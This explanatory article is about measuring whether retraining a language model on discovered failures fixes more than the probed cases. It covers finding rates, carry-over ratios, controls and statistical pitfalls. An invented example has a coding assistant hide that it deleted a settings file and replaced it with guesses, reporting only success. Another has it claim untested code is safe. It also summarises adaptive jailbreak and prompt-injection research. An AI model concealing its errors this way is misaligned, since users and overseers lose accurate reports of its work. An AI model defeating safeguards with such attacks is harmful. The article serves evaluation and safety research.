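# Does retraining an AI model on discovered failures fix more than the cases that were found?

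## What happens when a discovered failure is trained away and the model is probed again?

Language models are programs that write text and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer, using patterns learned from very large collections of data. Nobody specifies their behaviour line by line, so developers find out how a model behaves mostly by testing it. When a test reveals something they don't want, such as flattery, a false claim or help with a crime, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so they train the model further on examples of better behaviour and test it again.

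The second round of tests tends to look better than the first. The model may now behave better in general, or it may in effect have already seen the test questions during retraining. The difference matters because tests cover a tiny share of the situations that users will put a model in. Telling the two explanations apart requires choosing the second round of tests carefully.

### The cycle

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples and then refine it in post-training. Developers usually fix discovered failures in post-training, often with one or both of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect inputs together with the responses they want, and train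 the model to produce those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and a scoring procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. The scores may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

Microsoft (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, called its version of this alternation a "break-fix" cycle. For its Phi-3 family of small language models, the company assembled safety data, trained on it, and used a fixed set of tests to pick promising candidates. A separate red team then looked for inputs that made those candidates behave badly. The company listed the weaknesses found by the red team and the tests, and used that list to shape the next batch of training data. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026),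 in *A3*, describe much the same loop, which their project mostly automates with an AI agent, and note that people often had to repeat it several times before a fault went away.

In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a project's tests run faster. While working, the assistant deletes a settings file by mistake. It writes a replacement by guessing the old values, then reports only that the tests now take half the time. The report is true, but the programmer doesn't know that the settings are guesses. Evaluators would file this under a concern, which is a category of unwanted behaviour they look for. Here the concern is hiding one's own mistakes from the user.

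To learn how often a failure happens, evaluators write probes. A probe is one test input or scenario, such as a coding task in which something is likely to break, and evaluators might prepare 100 of them. People can run the probes by hand, as in much red teaming, or have other models do most of the work in an automated audit. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for such audits. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a "seed instruction". An auditor model then plays the user, invents the files and tools the scenario needs, and holds a conversation of many turns with the model under test. If an approach doesn't work, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. This makes it an adaptive prober, meaning that it changes its probes in response to how the tested model reacts. A judge model then scores each transcript on several dimensions, including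 deception of the user. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, now maintains a version called *Inspect Petri*, which comes with more than 170 ready-made seeds.

A probe counts as a finding if the model behaved badly according to a stated rule, and the choice of rule can change the results a lot. Microsoft's automated tests graded replies for severity from 0 (no harm) to 7. The company counted scores of 1 or more as defects for some kinds of harm, but only 3 or more for others. In the coding case, a sensible rule might be to count any closing message that leaves out an error the assistant made and noticed. If the rule didn't require the assistant to have noticed the error, plain oversights would count too. Judge models also make errors. Anthropic warns that Petri's judge can be inconsistent on borderline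 cases and can miss subtle misbehaviour, and recommends that researchers read a sample of the transcripts themselves.

Suppose 30 of the 100 probes produce a finding. The finding rate is then 30%, which should be reported with the search effort because a prober with more attempts or more skill would probably have found more. (When the probes are deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, researchers usually call this the attack success rate.) Output also varies between runs. The model may conceal something the first time it is given a probe and openly admit it the next, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running several trials of each test.

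To retrain the assistant with supervised fine-tuning, the developers would write the message it should have sent in each of the 30 scenarios, saying that it deleted the file and that the replacement is a guess. With reinforcement learning, they would run the assistant through the scenarios many times and reward it whenever it admitted what it had done. Either way, they should mix in tasks where nothing goes wrong, because an assistant can also learn to admit to errors it never made. Zhang and colleagues build a set of harmless counterparts to each set of harmful queries, which lets them check for that kind of overcorrection.

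After retraining the model, the developers still have to probe it for the same concern (re-probing), and they must choose which probes to run.

### Four levels of re-test

The most obvious probes to run again are the replay set, the exact 30 that produced findings last time. A developer can also write fresh probes, which test the same concern in new scenarios that were not used in training. For example, the assistant might overwrite a colleague's work or break a function that another program relies on. Other probes can test nearby concerns. Some of these keep the behaviour but move it to a new setting, as when an assistant reconciling invoices enters a payment twice, adds a correcting entry to make the totals agree, and reports that the books balance. Others change the behaviour slightly within the original setting, as when the assistant says it is certain that a piece of code is safe without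 having run it. A developer can also test distant concerns, which have no evident link to hidden mistakes. The overview of Anthropic's *Petri* lists several candidates, including efforts to avoid shutdown, attempts to gain influence, and cooperation with harmful requests.

The table gives invented results for three retrained versions of the coding assistant, to show how far apart these levels can come.

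| Findings on | Before retraining | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay set (30 probes) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh probes (100) | 30 | 28 | 5 | 4 |
| Nearby concerns (100) | 24 | 24 | 22 | 7 |
| Distant concerns (100) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Version A has learned 30 answers. Given that folder and that settings file, it repeats the confession from its training data, but elsewhere it behaves much as before. Version B has learned to end every job with a list of the files it changed or lost. This habit suits coding and covers nearly all the fresh probes, but it doesn't help with the invoices, where there are no lost files to list. Only Version C tells users about its errors across different kinds of work. A developer who ran only the replay set would see three perfect scores and have no reason to prefer one version to another.

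Retraining changes a model's weights until it gives the wanted response on the training cases, and many different changes would achieve that. Some amount to storing a reply for each case, while others change a disposition, meaning a tendency that shows up across situations. Testing the model on the training cases can't distinguish between these changes, because they all produce the wanted responses there. Researchers know this problem from ordinary tests of what models can do. Bengio and colleagues define data contamination as training a model on the questions of a benchmark (a fixed, standard test) that is later used to measure it, which inflates the score. A replay set included in the training data is contaminated in the same way, but deliberately.

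Repeating the original test is still useful. If the assistant still hides the deleted file after training on that exact scenario, the training didn't work, and the developer can put off the more expensive tests until it does. Software testing follows the same principle. *ISTQB Foundation Level*, a syllabus for software testers, sets repeating the steps that led to the failure as the minimum after a repair, and allows for new tests as well. A programmer who repairs ordinary software can also read the changed lines and reason about what else they affect. Nobody can yet do that reliably with the changed weights of a large model, so developers have to rely more on the additional tests.

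Fresh probes test whether the model learned anything beyond the cases it was retrained on, but how much they show depends on how different they are from those cases. A scenario that changes only a file name is technically new but almost worthless as a check. Anthropic found that current models are quite good at turning one seed into similar variants but poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so an evaluator who asks a model for variations may end up with near-copies of the originals. It helps to state whether only the names could vary or also the kind of mistake, the tools, and the pressure on the assistant to look competent.

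The developer uses nearby concerns to test a guess about what caused the failure. If the assistant hid the deletion because its earlier training had favoured reports that sound successful, the same cause should also affect the accounting task and the unearned certainty about untested code, and retraining that corrected it should reduce all of these failures. If only coding scenarios improve, either the retraining didn't fully correct the cause or the behaviours never shared one. Nearby results therefore need more interpretation than the others. Before the retraining, someone needs to have had a reason to consider the concerns related and to have checked that the old version failed on them.

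Concerns distant from the trained failure serve mainly as a comparison and a way to detect harm from the retraining. Retraining that stops a model from hiding its mistakes is no less successful if the rate of, for example, cooperation with harmful requests doesn't change. (The drop from 10 to 9 in the table is small enough to be chance.) A rise would be serious, since it would mean that the retraining had done damage elsewhere. A clear fall would be welcome but puzzling, and would need an explanation of why training honesty about coding errors affected such a different behavior.

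Zhang and colleagues build part of this ladder into their data. They sort generated queries into categories, which they call hypotheses, and use 70% of the queries for training and 20% for validation, both from the same categories. The remaining 10% come from categories that differ markedly from the trained ones. The validation queries are fresh probes, and the last group partly covers nearby concerns. However, the validation results help decide which training settings to keep, so those queries influence the finished model even though it never trains on them. Strictly held-out probes are used neither for training nor for choosing the training method.

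### Checking old failures and looking for new ones

After five rounds, a developer's replay sets may hold several hundred old findings. These are worth keeping because later training for an unrelated purpose can bring an old fault back. Software teams keep such cases in a regression suite, a collection of tests they rerun after every change to check that what worked before still works. Anthropic recommends the same for systems built on language models and expects a pass rate close to 100% on these tests, so that any drop signals a fault.

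A suite of this kind has a low finding rate by design, because it consists of cases that developers have already dealt with, and any case that still fails goes back for more training. The rate therefore falls over successive rounds almost regardless of how the model behaves on everything else. Anthropic makes a similar point about ability tests, saying that a test a system always passes can detect a regression but not an improvement.

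Someone searching for new failures has no fixed list and probes wherever the current version looks weak. Microsoft used fixed benchmarks to track progress and compare candidates, and relied on its red team to cover newly emerging harms and the latest attack methods. The red team worked independently of the people who did the training. It took its categories of harm from a company-wide standard, and these did not necessarily match the categories in the training data. That separation seems to me the most useful part of this arrangement, because a team that probes only for what the trainers had in mind will tend to confirm that the training worked.

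Results from a regression suite and from a red team's search for new failures aren't directly comparable. A developer can report that only 1% of the regression suite still fails in the same week that a red team finds a dozen new ways to make the assistant hide its errors. Those findings don't necessarily mean that the model got worse, because the red team may have had more time or better ideas. To compare the old and new versions, the developer has to search both with the same effort and the same rule for what counts as a failure.

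### Two readings of a falling rate

Suppose the rate at which probes find the assistant hiding mistakes drops from 30% to 2% after retraining. The retraining may have made the assistant more likely to tell users about its errors in general, including in the many situations the probes didn't test. Or the assistant may have learned to behave well only on these probes and similar ones, and still hide errors about as often as before everywhere else. Such a shallow fix leaves the developer worse informed than before, because the scenarios that used to expose the behaviour no longer do.

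If retraining changed the underlying tendency, findings should fall on fresh probes and nearby concerns as well as on the replay set. If the fix is shallow, a gap should open between the replay set and the others. This is the generalisation gap, and the next section gives a formula for it. Real results can lie anywhere between these extremes, as Version B's do, and the useful question is then how far the improvement extends. Even if findings fall at every level, some doubt remains, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

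How much a shallow fix matters depends on how broad the fault is. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider it sensible to train directly on the test cases for some narrow problems, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). Where the test cases stand for a much broader failure, they expect such training to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". The coding assistant's fault could be either kind. If it kept quiet about the settings file because one faulty tool reports deletions in a confusing format, then training it to read that format fixes the whole problem. If it kept quiet because it tends to present its work as a success, users will meet the same behaviour in many situations beyond the 30 retrained scenarios.

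## How do you measure whether the finding rate fell, and how far the fix carried over?

To tell a general improvement from a shallow fix, you need at least the finding rates before and after retraining, on both the probed cases and nearby concerns. Making these four rates comparable is difficult because "finding rate" can mean several things, and the same retraining can look very effective under one definition and barely effective under another.

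### Ways to count findings

The simplest measure is the rate per probe, as in the earlier example of 30 findings in 100 probes. If evaluators run each probe several times, they average the results. This rate estimates how often a user who encounters such a situation once will see the bad behaviour. It suits faults that come up in ordinary work, like the coding assistant that hides a deleted file.

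Someone attacking a model doesn't stop after one attempt. To allow for that, evaluators can give every scenario a fixed budget of K attempts and count the share of scenarios with at least one finding. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of producing a finding, then:

rate at budget K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose retraining cuts p, the chance that a single attempt finds a failure, from 10% to 2%, which is an 80% reduction. With 100 attempts per scenario, the chance of finding at least one failure only falls from almost 100% to 87%, a reduction of 13%. The rate per attempt matters for people who ask once, and the rate over many attempts matters when attackers are persistent or when a product has so many users that somebody will keep retrying.

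Two success rates aren't comparable if one counts a single try per prompt and the other counts the best of many. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate could pick the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the other got a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the reported rates are weak evidence of which method is better. A developer would make the same mistake by testing the old model with an audit that retries and the new model with single runs.

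The formula also fails when it is applied to an average. Suppose a set of scenarios has an average finding rate of 1% per attempt. If every scenario has that same 1% chance, 100 attempts at each will produce a finding in about 63% of them. If one scenario in a hundred always fails and the rest never do, only 1% will produce a finding, however many attempts are made. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore separates attempts that each use a newly drawn request, where the average is enough, from repeated attempts at one request, where the spread of chances also matters. Evaluators can avoid the problem by running the full number of attempts on both versions and recording the result of each.

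A third option is to record how long it takes to find a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) rated search methods by the expected number of episodes, or the expected time, before the first failure. This is the right measure when a determined prober eventually finds a failure in both versions of the model, because the finding rate at a large budget would then be close to 100% before and after retraining. A later section covers such figures published by the UK AI Security Institute for released models.

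In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an automated attacker succeeded against AI agents. The attacker tried up to ten plans per scenario and stopped at the first success. The researchers plotted a discovery curve, which shows the share of scenarios with a success after one plan, after two, and so on, and added up these shares to get a single number. As an invented example, suppose the shares after one, two and three plans are 40%, 50% and 60% before retraining, and 10%, 30% and 60% afterwards. The final share is the same, but the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.0 because the attacker now needs more plans to succeed.

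Talokar and colleagues treat searches that end without a finding as censored, meaning that the first success would have taken more than the budget allowed. Leaving these searches out can reverse the result. If ten searches all succeed on the old model, after five attempts on average, but only the two easiest succeed on the new model, after one attempt each, the average time to a finding drops from five attempts to one. The new model then looks easier to break, although it is much harder. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such data, can also adjust for the difficulty of individual scenarios. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fits several kinds of survival model to the time until a language model fails.

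### How far the rate fell and how much carried over

Three formulas cover most of what a developer needs:

relative reduction = (rate before − rate after) / rate before

generalisation gap = relative reduction on probed cases − relative reduction on nearby concerns

carry-over ratio = relative reduction on nearby concerns / relative reduction on probed cases

Suppose a developer runs 400 probes of one concern, retrains the model on the failures, and runs the same 400 probes again. The developer also runs 400 probes of a related concern before and after the retraining, but keeps these out of the training data.

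| | Findings before | Findings after | Fall | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probed cases | 120 of 400 (30%) | 12 of 400 (3%) | 27 points | 90% |
| Nearby concern | 100 of 400 (25%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 5 points | 20% |

The generalisation gap is 90% minus 20%, or 70 percentage points. The carry-over ratio is 20 divided by 90, or 0.22, so the nearby concern improved a little over a fifth as much as the probed one. The developer reruns all 400 probed cases, not just the 120 that failed, because cases picked because they failed tend to do better on a second run even if the model hasn't changed (see the next section).

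The formulas use relative reductions because the two concerns start from different rates. A nearby concern that starts at 5% can't fall by 27 points. The fall in points still belongs in the results because it shows how many failures users avoid.

The carry-over ratio does not seem to have a standard name in the literature. The closest terms come from research on repairing neural networks, much of it on networks far smaller than a chatbot. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines "generalization efficacy" as the accuracy on similar, unrepaired inputs after the repair minus the accuracy before, which is the same kind of measure as the 5 points in the table. It uses "drawdown" for accuracy lost on unrelated inputs. *Arachne* (2019) reports a "repair rate" for known failures and a "break rate" for cases that used to work, and *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural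 Networks* (2024) has a "repair generalization rate". None of these measures divides the nearby improvement by the probed one.

The ratio should always appear with the two reductions used to calculate it. A ratio of 0.22 could come from reductions of 90% and 20%, or from 9% and 2%, where the retraining hardly did anything. When the probed reduction is small, a few more or fewer findings will also change the ratio a lot.

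### Is a fall of five points real?

Another 400 nearby probes would not have produced exactly 100 and 80 findings. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, measured on separate samples of n₁ and n₂ probes, is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

For the nearby concern, this gives a fall of 5 points, plus or minus about 5.8, so the data fit anything from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 10.8. For the probed cases, the fall is 27 points, plus or minus 4.8. The corresponding carry-over ratio is between slightly below zero and about 0.43. The developer can be confident that most of the improvement did not carry over, but can't tell whether any of it did.

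More probes would help, but the developer would need about 1,100 for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 25% to 20%.

A developer can get a narrower interval without adding probes by running the same nearby probes on both versions and comparing each probe's two results. Suppose that 30 of the probes that failed before now pass, and 10 that passed now fail. The totals are still 100 and 80 failures, but the interval shrinks to 5 points plus or minus 3.1, which excludes zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the formulas for both designs and explains that pairing usually helps because whatever makes a question hard affects both models, so it cancels out of the comparison. The calculation requires each probe's result, so a developer who saved only the totals can't do it afterwards.

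The interval is also too narrow when the probes are related or the sample is small. If the 400 probes are really 40 scenarios with ten variations each, the variations tend to pass or fail together, so they carry less information than 400 separate scenarios. With a correlation of 0.3 between variations of the same scenario, they carry as much information as about 108 independent probes, and the margin grows from 5.8 points to about 11. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which stayed close to 95% and take a few lines of code.

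An interval of this kind doesn't account for mistakes by the judge model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. The measured failure rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. Retraining changes how a model writes, so it could easily change how often the judge goes wrong. If the judge caught every nearby failure in the old model but only four in five in the new one, the measured rate would fall from 25% to 20% even if the model failed just as often. The remedy is to have people check a sample of verdicts for each version separately.

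### What would have happened anyway

Even a well-measured fall in the finding rate may not be caused by the failure data. Retraining usually includes other material, such as ordinary conversations and coding tasks, and any further training can shift a model's behaviour. To separate the effects, the developer trains a control, which is a second copy of the old model trained in the same way but without the failure data.

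Suppose the control's nearby rate falls from 25% to 21%. The fixed model's rate fell to 20%, so the failure data account for about 1 point of the 5-point drop, and the rest would have come from the further training alone. If the control's rate on the probed cases stays at 30%, the carry-over ratio drops from 0.22 to about 0.05. The 1-point difference is very uncertain, with an interval of plus or minus 5.6 points, and confirming it would take about 25,000 probes per model. A developer would conclude that any carry-over was too small to matter much.

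A control can also show that a fix did more than it seemed to. If the control's nearby rate had risen to 28%, we would attribute 8 points to the failure data, because they would have prevented a rise as well as producing the visible fall. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) measured how safely two small open models behaved right after safety training, and again after further fine-tuning. Raising the share of safety examples improved the later result faster than the immediate one, so a fix can have effects that appear only after further training.

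The control should match the fixed model in everything except the failure data. If failures made up a tenth of the fixed model's training examples, the control should get ordinary examples in their place, so that both get the same amount of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) made a matched comparison of this kind, though it tested a different training component. It kept the data, the reward and the random seed (the number that sets the order of chance events in training) the same in both versions, and scored eight responses to each of 200 prompts. It states that its uncertainty intervals reflect the choice of prompts and the randomness of responses, but not differences between training runs. Two copies trained identically from different seeds can have somewhat different finding rates. With one fixed model and one control, a gap of a point or two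 may come only from this variation, so it's better to train several of each if the budget allows.

### When the new version produces no findings

If retraining works well, the developer may run 100 fresh probes and find no failures. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the developer can be certain the model never fails.

A better bound is the highest true rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of no findings in n independent probes is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So 100 clean probes are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, and 400 with up to about 0.75%. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the developer would need about 3,000 clean probes.

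Even a failure rate within these limits can mean many failures in real use. If a million users meet this kind of situation, a rate of 0.75% means 7,500 failures. A model can therefore pass a small trial and still produce dangerous answers once it handles billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each request triggers the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more requests. From that pattern they could forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of requests tested.

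The 3/n bound applies only to situations like the ones probed, and it assumes that the probes are independent and that the judge catches every failure. Running 40 scenarios ten times each doesn't count as 400 independent probes. If the judge misses one failure in five, the bound for 400 clean probes rises from 0.75% to about 0.94%.

### Looking at the results as they come in

Evaluators rarely fix the number of probes in advance. They might run 50, look at the results, and run more where something seems wrong. Ordinary significance tests don't allow for this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps rechecking such a test and stops as soon as it is significant is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

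Their alternative works like a series of bets. Suppose the claim is that a model behaves well at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a group that looks weak, and draws a probe from it at random. If the auditor bets that the failure rate there is 30%, against the 10% the claim allows, a finding multiplies the stake by 3 (0.3 divided by 0.1) and a clean result multiplies it by about 0.78 (0.7 divided by 0.9). If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Four findings in the first eight probes would take it to about 30, enough to reject the claim at the 5% level.

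For an error rate of α, the stake has to reach 1/α. This guarantee, which statisticians call "anytime-valid", holds no matter how often the auditor checks the results, how they use each result to choose the next group, or when they stop.

Declaring that a model has passed is harder, because a search that found nothing may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore separately test the auditor's claim that the search will have settled on a failing group within m probes. They prove that no valid test can provide useful evidence against this claim before all m probes have been used. After that, a run of good results counts as evidence against the claim, and the model passes once that evidence is strong enough.

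A pass is weaker evidence when the auditor is worse at finding failures. Zhou and colleagues simulated a system with a built-in weakness in chemistry questions, and auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed it. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it with 15 to 25 observations. They also prove that a pass would rule out every sizeable failing group if the auditor were certain to find one eventually and had a large enough budget, but few real audits come close to meeting those conditions.

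When used for re-probing, the method can show, often with little effort, that a pocket of bad behaviour survived the retraining, but it doesn't provide the rates in the formulas above. An auditor who seeks out weak spots will find more failures than a typical user would, at a rate that depends on the auditor's skill. To calculate the reduction and the ratio, the developer still needs a sample of nearby probes chosen in advance.

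The guarantee also covers only one version at a time. If a developer runs independent audits on five successive versions, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 23%. Requiring the stake to reach 100 instead of 20 cuts the risk per version to 1% and keeps the total below 5%.

### An earlier version of the same experiment

Researchers were retraining language models on discovered failures and measuring what changed before chatbots became common. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) studied challenge datasets, which are sets of test questions altered to trip up models that do well on the standard version. In one dataset, models had to judge whether a second sentence followed from the first, with the words "and true is true" added to the second. People ignore the added words, but the models' accuracy dropped.

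Liu and colleagues trained each model a little further on a small number of altered questions. They then tested it on held-out altered questions and on the original test. They described three possible outcomes:

- **The model does well on both tests.** This happened with the added "and true is true" and with a similar set that added a negation. One model needed only 100 examples to recover over 90% of its lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues concluded that the original training data had lacked variety, and that the model itself was capable of the task.
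- **Neither score changes.** Misspelled words and very long first sentences stayed about as hard as before, which suggests a weakness that a few more examples can't repair.
- **The original score gets worse.** On questions about numbers, one model recovered all its lost accuracy after 100 examples but became much worse at the original test.

The numerical result shows how a model can pass a test without learning the skill. A hundred examples seemed too few to teach arithmetic, so Liu and colleagues looked at the questions. About a third contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same correct answer. Three simple rules of this kind were enough to score over 80%. The model had probably learned similar rules, which worked on the altered questions but led to errors on the original ones.

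Later studies found the same trade-off. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained table-reasoning models on 100 to 300 altered examples, and accuracy rose on the altered questions but fell on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addressed the concern that this kind of training fits a model to quirks of the challenge set.

When applied to safety fixes, this method leaves nearby concerns untested. Liu and colleagues built their held-out questions by the same recipe as the training questions, so they tested only fresh probes. A model that had merely learned to skip the words "and true is true" would count as fully fixed. (They use "generalization gap" to mean the drop in accuracy from the original test to the altered one.) Their practice of testing ordinary tasks alongside the repaired ones does carry over well, since worse performance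 on ordinary tasks can expose a shortcut that the finding rate hides.

### When a gap does not mean a shallow fix

A large generalisation gap is consistent with a shallow fix, but it can also arise because the nearby probes are harder. For example, if the probed scenarios put mild pressure on the coding assistant to look competent, and in the nearby ones it faces being replaced, the same change in its behaviour could be enough for the mild cases and too weak for the others. The developer can check for this with a method suggested by the inoculation experiment, which is to train a spare copy of the model directly on some of the nearby cases and test it on others. If that copy also barely improves, the nearby failures are hard to fix with this kind of training in general, and their persistence is only weak evidence that the original fix was narrow.

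The nearby rate may also have been close to zero from the start. If 4 of 400 probes failed before retraining and 3 fail afterwards, the relative reduction is 25% and the gap looks wide, but both results depend on a single probe. So few failures can't show whether the fix carried over. The developer needs a concern with a higher starting rate, or far more probes.

Alternatively, the two failures may have had different causes. The accounting assistant may report balanced books because it didn't notice that it had entered a payment twice. Training the model to admit known errors can't fix that, even if it completely stops the model from hiding deleted files, so the gap doesn't mean the fix is shallow. Reading the old version's failed transcripts before retraining is an easy way to catch this.

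The table below gives the most likely explanation for each pattern, assuming that both versions of the model were tested with the same search effort and an equally reliable judge.

| Probed cases | Nearby concerns | Other evidence | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | Large fall | Control barely changes, ordinary tasks hold up | The fix carried over, at least as far as the nearby probes reach |
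| Large fall | Little change, with a narrow interval | Direct training on nearby cases works, and the causes appear to match | Shallow fix |
| Large fall | Small fall, with an interval that includes zero | None yet | Carry-over unproven; run more probes or pair them |
| Large fall | Moderate fall | Control falls about as much on nearby concerns | The further training caused the nearby fall, not the failure data |
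| Large fall | Little change | Direct training on nearby cases also fails | The nearby cases are harder to fix, so the gap says little about the fix |
| Large fall | Rate near zero before and after | None needed | The nearby probes can't measure carry-over |
| Large fall | Any | Ordinary tasks get worse | Possible shortcut or overcorrection; read the transcripts |
| Little change | Little change | Control is similar | The retraining didn't work |
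| No findings in n fresh probes | Not yet tested | Independent probes, reliable judge | The true rate on such probes is probably below 3/n; carry-over is unknown |

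## When can the finding rate fall without the model behaving better?

The formulas for the reduction and the carry-over ratio assume that the rates before and after retraining measure the same thing, but often they don't. A developer may have picked the probes in a way that guarantees a better second result, switched to a more lenient judge, or trained the model to do less work. In each case, the model can look much improved while misbehaving as readily as before. A little extra testing can expose most of these errors. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the hardest problem to rule out.

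### Choosing the probes that failed

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 probes once each. Unknown to the developer, 900 of them make the model misbehave 2% of the time, and the other 100 do so 40% of the time. The first group will produce about 18 findings and the second about 40, for a total of 58. The developer retrains the model on these 58 cases, but the retraining has no effect.

When the developer runs the 58 probes again, the 18 from the first group still have a 2% chance of failing, and the 40 from the second group still have a 40% chance. About 16 of the 58 (28%) will fail. Failures on the replay set therefore fall from 58 to about 16, an apparent improvement of 72%, even though the model has not changed.

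Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A probe gets into the replay set partly because it is good at exposing the fault and partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the second run. If p is each probe's chance of failing, the expected result on an unchanged model is:

failure rate on re-running the findings = average of p² / average of p

If every probe either always fails or never does, the rate on the second run is 100% and there is no false improvement. If all probes have the same chance of failing, the rate falls to the original finding rate, which is 5.8% in this example. The false improvement is therefore largest for faults that appear erratically.

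To detect it, the developer can run the replay set again on the old model. Suppose the retrained model fails on 10 of the 58 probes. That is an 83% reduction from the original 58 failures, but only a 38% reduction from the 16 that the old model would produce on a second run. With so few probes, the difference between 16 and 10 could easily be chance. Running all 1,000 probes on both versions gives a better answer but takes more runs.

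A stricter entry rule doesn't solve the problem. If the developer kept only probes that failed twice in a row, about 16 would remain. They would fail about 39% of the time on a third run, because even the most failure-prone probes in this example fail only 40% of the time.

The same thing happens when a developer chooses between several retrained models. If ten models all have a true finding rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 100 probes, the lowest measured rate will be about 6% on average. Only probes held out from the selection would show the real rate.

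### Probes that stood still

Fixed probes are inputs that worked against an earlier model, but a serious attacker will try something else as soon as those inputs stop working.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this error can be by retesting 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. (A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against the user's wishes.) Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, based on fixed attacks or on automated attacks that were weak or not designed for the defence. When attackers kept revising their attempts based on the results, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

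Three of the 12 defences relied on training a model against known attacks, much like the retraining cycle. Attacks on one of them, MetaSecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time in the same setting when the attacker adapted to the defence. The other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case tested. Years earlier, research on image recognition had also found that training against attacks prepared in advance gave little protection against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack they generated.

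These results show that the defences can be broken, but not how often a casual attacker would succeed. The attackers had large computing budgets, and Nasr and colleagues accept that some of the defences still stop unsophisticated attempts. The tests also differed between defences, so the failure rates can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting flaws in the scoring.

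*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller but still large difference. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best on fixed attacks. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate across all cases is probably lower.

An evaluator can check for this by giving an adaptive prober the same budget against the old and new models. If the new model fails fewer of the fixed probes but the adaptive prober succeeds as often as before, the retraining mostly blocked old inputs. Automated probers can miss a lot, though. When Nasr and colleagues tested an automated search and a group of human attackers on the same subset of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% of them and the humans in all of them. The prober should also be different from the attacker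 that supplied the training cases, but OpenAI has used its GPT-Red system for both.

### A different judge or a shorter search

The finding rate can fall because a different model judges the second round of probing. Months can pass between rounds, and the first judge may no longer be available. If the new judge applies the same written rule more leniently, the finding rate falls for every model it scores.

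Evaluators can measure this effect by keeping the old transcripts and having the new judge score them too. Suppose the old judge found failures in 30% of the old model's transcripts, and the new judge finds failures in 18% of the new model's. If the new judge finds failures in 22% of the old transcripts, then 8 points of the 12-point drop come from the change of judge and 4 from the change of model. A developer who kept the first round's score but not its transcripts can't separate the two.

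A reader of *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, discussed below, suspected that a change of judge explained part of a large jump between two stages of training. The reader had found a note in the project's files saying that one judge had become unavailable and that different stages had different judges. The researchers replied that the note was out of date and that the published comparison used one judge throughout.

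Keeping the same judge doesn't remove errors caused by changes in the model's writing. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent replies to safety prompts and that automated verdicts on these replies were unreliable. The choice of benchmark or judge could also change their conclusions about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe. A garbled reply may contain nothing harmful, but it shouldn't be counted as good behaviour.

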